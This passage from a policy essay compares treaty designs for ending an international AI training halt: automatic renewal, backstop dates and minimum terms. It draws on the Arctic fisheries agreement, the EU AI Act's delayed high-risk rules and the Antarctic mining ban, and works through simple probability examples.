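The agreement took effect on 25 June 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2018). Its first term lasts 16 years, until June 2037. The agreement then continues for five years at a time unless a member objects, either at the last meeting before a term ends or in writing at least six months before it ends.

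One government could therefore end the agreement for all ten members by sending a letter before the end of December 2036, without giving a reason or showing that the fish stocks could support a fishery. Under the text in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, a member that only wants to send out its own boats can instead withdraw on six months' notice, even during the first term, and the others remain bound.

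The agreement also includes conditions. The members run a joint research programme and meet at least every two years to consider whether the area could support sustainable fishing. If they think it could, they can decide to negotiate a new organisation to manage it. Vessels can start fishing commercially once such an organisation has adopted rules, or under temporary rules that the members set themselves. But the members take important decisions by consensus, so any of them can block those temporary rules. One government could block a managed fishery in 2030, then object to renewal and open the area to unmanaged fishing in 2037.

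Automatic renewal protects a halt against neglect but not against opposition. One objecting government can still stop the renewal, just as it could if ten governments had to renew the agreement by consensus. But under automatic renewal, the agreement doesn't end because a government misses a meeting, holds an election at the wrong time or fails to make up its mind.

Suppose each of the ten members has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. If a single objection ends the agreement, the chance of automatic renewal is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). Drafters could raise it to about 91 per cent by requiring two objections, though a government that fears being trapped in the agreement would resist that change.

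The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses automatic renewal. It lets the European Commission, which proposes and carries out EU law, adjust certain details of the Act for five years at a time. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these powers continue for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before they end. The Commission must report on the powers at least nine months before the first term ends, so both bodies have at least six months to read the report and decide. An AI pause could use the same timetable, with the evaluators' findings in place of the Commission's report.

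### A condition with a backstop date: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, schools or border control. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were waiting for technical standards, because the law presumes that a system built to an official standard meets the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

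The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed starting the rules once companies had the help they needed to follow them. The Commission would first have to formally decide that standards, guidelines or other support were available. The rules would then apply to stand-alone systems after six months and to AI built into products such as toys and lifts after 12 months. Even if the standards were still missing, the rules would apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028.

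This proposal would have postponed rules about AI, and companies could have kept developing and selling high-risk systems in the meantime. The backstop therefore assured people who wanted regulation that the delay would end, whereas a backstop in a halt on AI assures companies that they will be able to resume.

The legislators dropped the condition and kept the dates. Ireland told the Council of the EU in February 2026 that fixed extensions were essential for legal certainty. By mid-March the Council and two parliamentary committees favoured fixed dates, according to *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the full Parliament then backed them by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, to ensure "predictability and legal certainty". The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according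 to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The law made the Commission's two backstop dates the ordinary start dates. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied.

The condition would not have achieved much anyway. For stand-alone systems, it would have mattered only if the Commission had confirmed before 2 June 2027 that support was available, because after that the backstop would come first. Even an immediate decision would have brought the rules forward by less than a year, and companies might have had only six months' notice. A condition is therefore worth the uncertainty only if the backstop is a long way off.

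A backstop date also affects how hard companies work to meet the condition. Suppose a halt ends when a developer can prove that its next model is controllable, or after five years at the latest. A company that expects to have the proof in year three has good reason to fund the research, because it could resume two years early. A company that expects to need six years gains nothing by finishing, so it might spend the money on chips for the day the halt ends. A backstop therefore weakens the incentive to work on safety if safety is harder to achieve than the drafters expected.

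A backstop date may not be final either. The EU had also set August 2026 as a fixed date, but moved it when the standards were late. If most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will probably ask for another delay. Supporters of an AI halt could also ask for a later backstop, but they would need enough votes to get it.

### A minimum term followed by conditions: mining in Antarctica

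A pause could have a fixed first term, during which nothing can end it, and then last until its conditions are met. The ban on mining in Antarctica comes close. Countries agreed to it in 1991 as part of an environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which took effect in 1998. For the first 50 years, the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs can change the ban only if they all agree. From 2048, any of them can call a conference to review the protocol, where a majority can adopt changes. But the conference cannot lift the mining ban unless there are binding rules in force for deciding whether and how to allow mining.

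The ban continues after 2048 if nobody acts, although people sometimes describe that as the year it expires. Ending it would still be very hard, because a change takes effect only if every country that had a vote in 1991 ratifies it. To provide a way out of a stalemate, the drafters let any member leave with two years' notice if a conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect three years later.

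The 1992 American law on nuclear testing and Finke's treaty also start with a fixed term, but Finke's treaty then ends unless the signatories have agreed on conditions or an extension.

A minimum term prevents an early exit based on a hasty judgement. Companies can't push evaluators to approve a model in year two, and a new government can't appoint friendlier evaluators to end the halt at once. In the earlier worked example, where safety takes 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, yearly tests from year three let companies resume too early in about 25 per cent of cases if evaluators miss a danger 5 per cent of the time. If testing can't begin until year five, the chance falls to

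¼ × [2 − 0.95⁵ − 0.95¹⁵] ≈ 19 per cent

The exponents are again the number of tests held too early, which is now 5 if safety takes 10 years and 15 if it takes 20. The disadvantage is a longer unnecessary wait when researchers succeed quickly. If two years are enough, companies wait three years longer than they need to, instead of one. The average unnecessary halt rises from three months to nine months, not counting any stalemate.

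A minimum term doesn't settle what the conditions should be, who judges them or what happens if governments can't agree. It gives people five years to work on those questions, but they may still have no test that anyone trusts when the term ends. The halt would then have no foreseeable end, as Barnett feared.

The term is also only as binding as the law that sets it. Even if a statute said the pause must last five years, Congress could repeal it in the second. A treaty needs a restriction on leaving to hold its members for the full term. The Paris Agreement, for example, barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for three years. The Arctic fishing agreement has no such restriction, so a country can leave before the 16-year first term ends.

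### One AI halt under all four designs

Suppose ten governments, including the United States and China, agree to cap the computation used to train AI models from 1 January 2028. In the fifth year, independent evaluators report on whether developers can keep a stronger model under control. The condition is met only if all ten governments accept a favourable report, and all ten must also agree to extend or change the treaty. The backstop date is 31 December 2032, and automatic renewal would add five years. For now, assume no government leaves the treaty.

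| Design | If the condition is met | If it is not met | If members disagree | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review without expiry | The halt ends only if all ten also vote to lift it | It continues | It continues | Stopping for too long |
| Automatic renewal | The halt ends if any member objects to renewal | It continues if nobody objects | It ends if a member who wants to resume objects | Resuming too early |
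| Condition with a backstop | The halt ends as soon as all ten accept the report | It ends on 31 December 2032 unless all ten extend it | It ends on 31 December 2032 | Resuming too early |
| Minimum term, then conditions | The halt ends on 31 December 2032 | It continues | It continues | Stopping for too long |

When members disagree, a review or a minimum term favors a single member that wants the halt to continue. That member holds the reverse veto that Caron described at the Security Council. Automatic renewal or a backstop instead favors a single member that wants to resume.

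The reverse veto is stronger under a review. A member could accept that AI had become safe and still refuse to lift the halt, perhaps because it led the field and wanted its rivals held back. After a minimum term, the same member would have to dispute the evaluators' report, which would be awkward if the evidence was clear.

A member that wants the pause to end can achieve this more easily with a backstop than with automatic renewal, because it only has to withhold its consent to an extension or let the talks run out of time. To stop an automatic renewal, it has to object openly, and the others will know whom to blame. But every five years it can also use the threat of an objection to bargain.

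Suppose the evaluators report that stronger models are still dangerous, and each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of wanting to resume anyway. Automatic renewal succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, as in the Arctic example. Members who try to extend the backstop have at best the same chance of success. With a review or a minimum term, the halt almost certainly continues.

If the report is favourable instead, and each member has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to keep the halt anyway, the review leads to a restart only about 60 per cent of the time. After a minimum term, members who wanted to keep the halt would have to dispute the report, which might reduce each member's chance of doing so to 2 per cent. Companies would then resume on schedule about 82 per cent of the time. Under the other two designs, the halt almost certainly ends.

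Many of these failures come from letting one government out of ten decide. If seven votes were enough to lift the halt, and it otherwise continued, one eccentric member could not end or prolong it alone. A drafter could also require all ten votes until year five and seven after that, much as the Antarctic protocol lowers its threshold for adopting changes over time. A backstop could raise the cap by one step instead of removing it, so that a deadlock leads to slightly larger training runs rather than a race.

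Voting rules would do less to restrain the United States and China. Either could leave after losing a vote, and the other would probably not stay bound for long. Whether a halt lasts through a deadlock therefore also depends on how quickly those two governments can withdraw. Under the 12 months' notice that Scher and colleagues propose, a government that gave notice at the end of 2032 could start training at the end of 2033.
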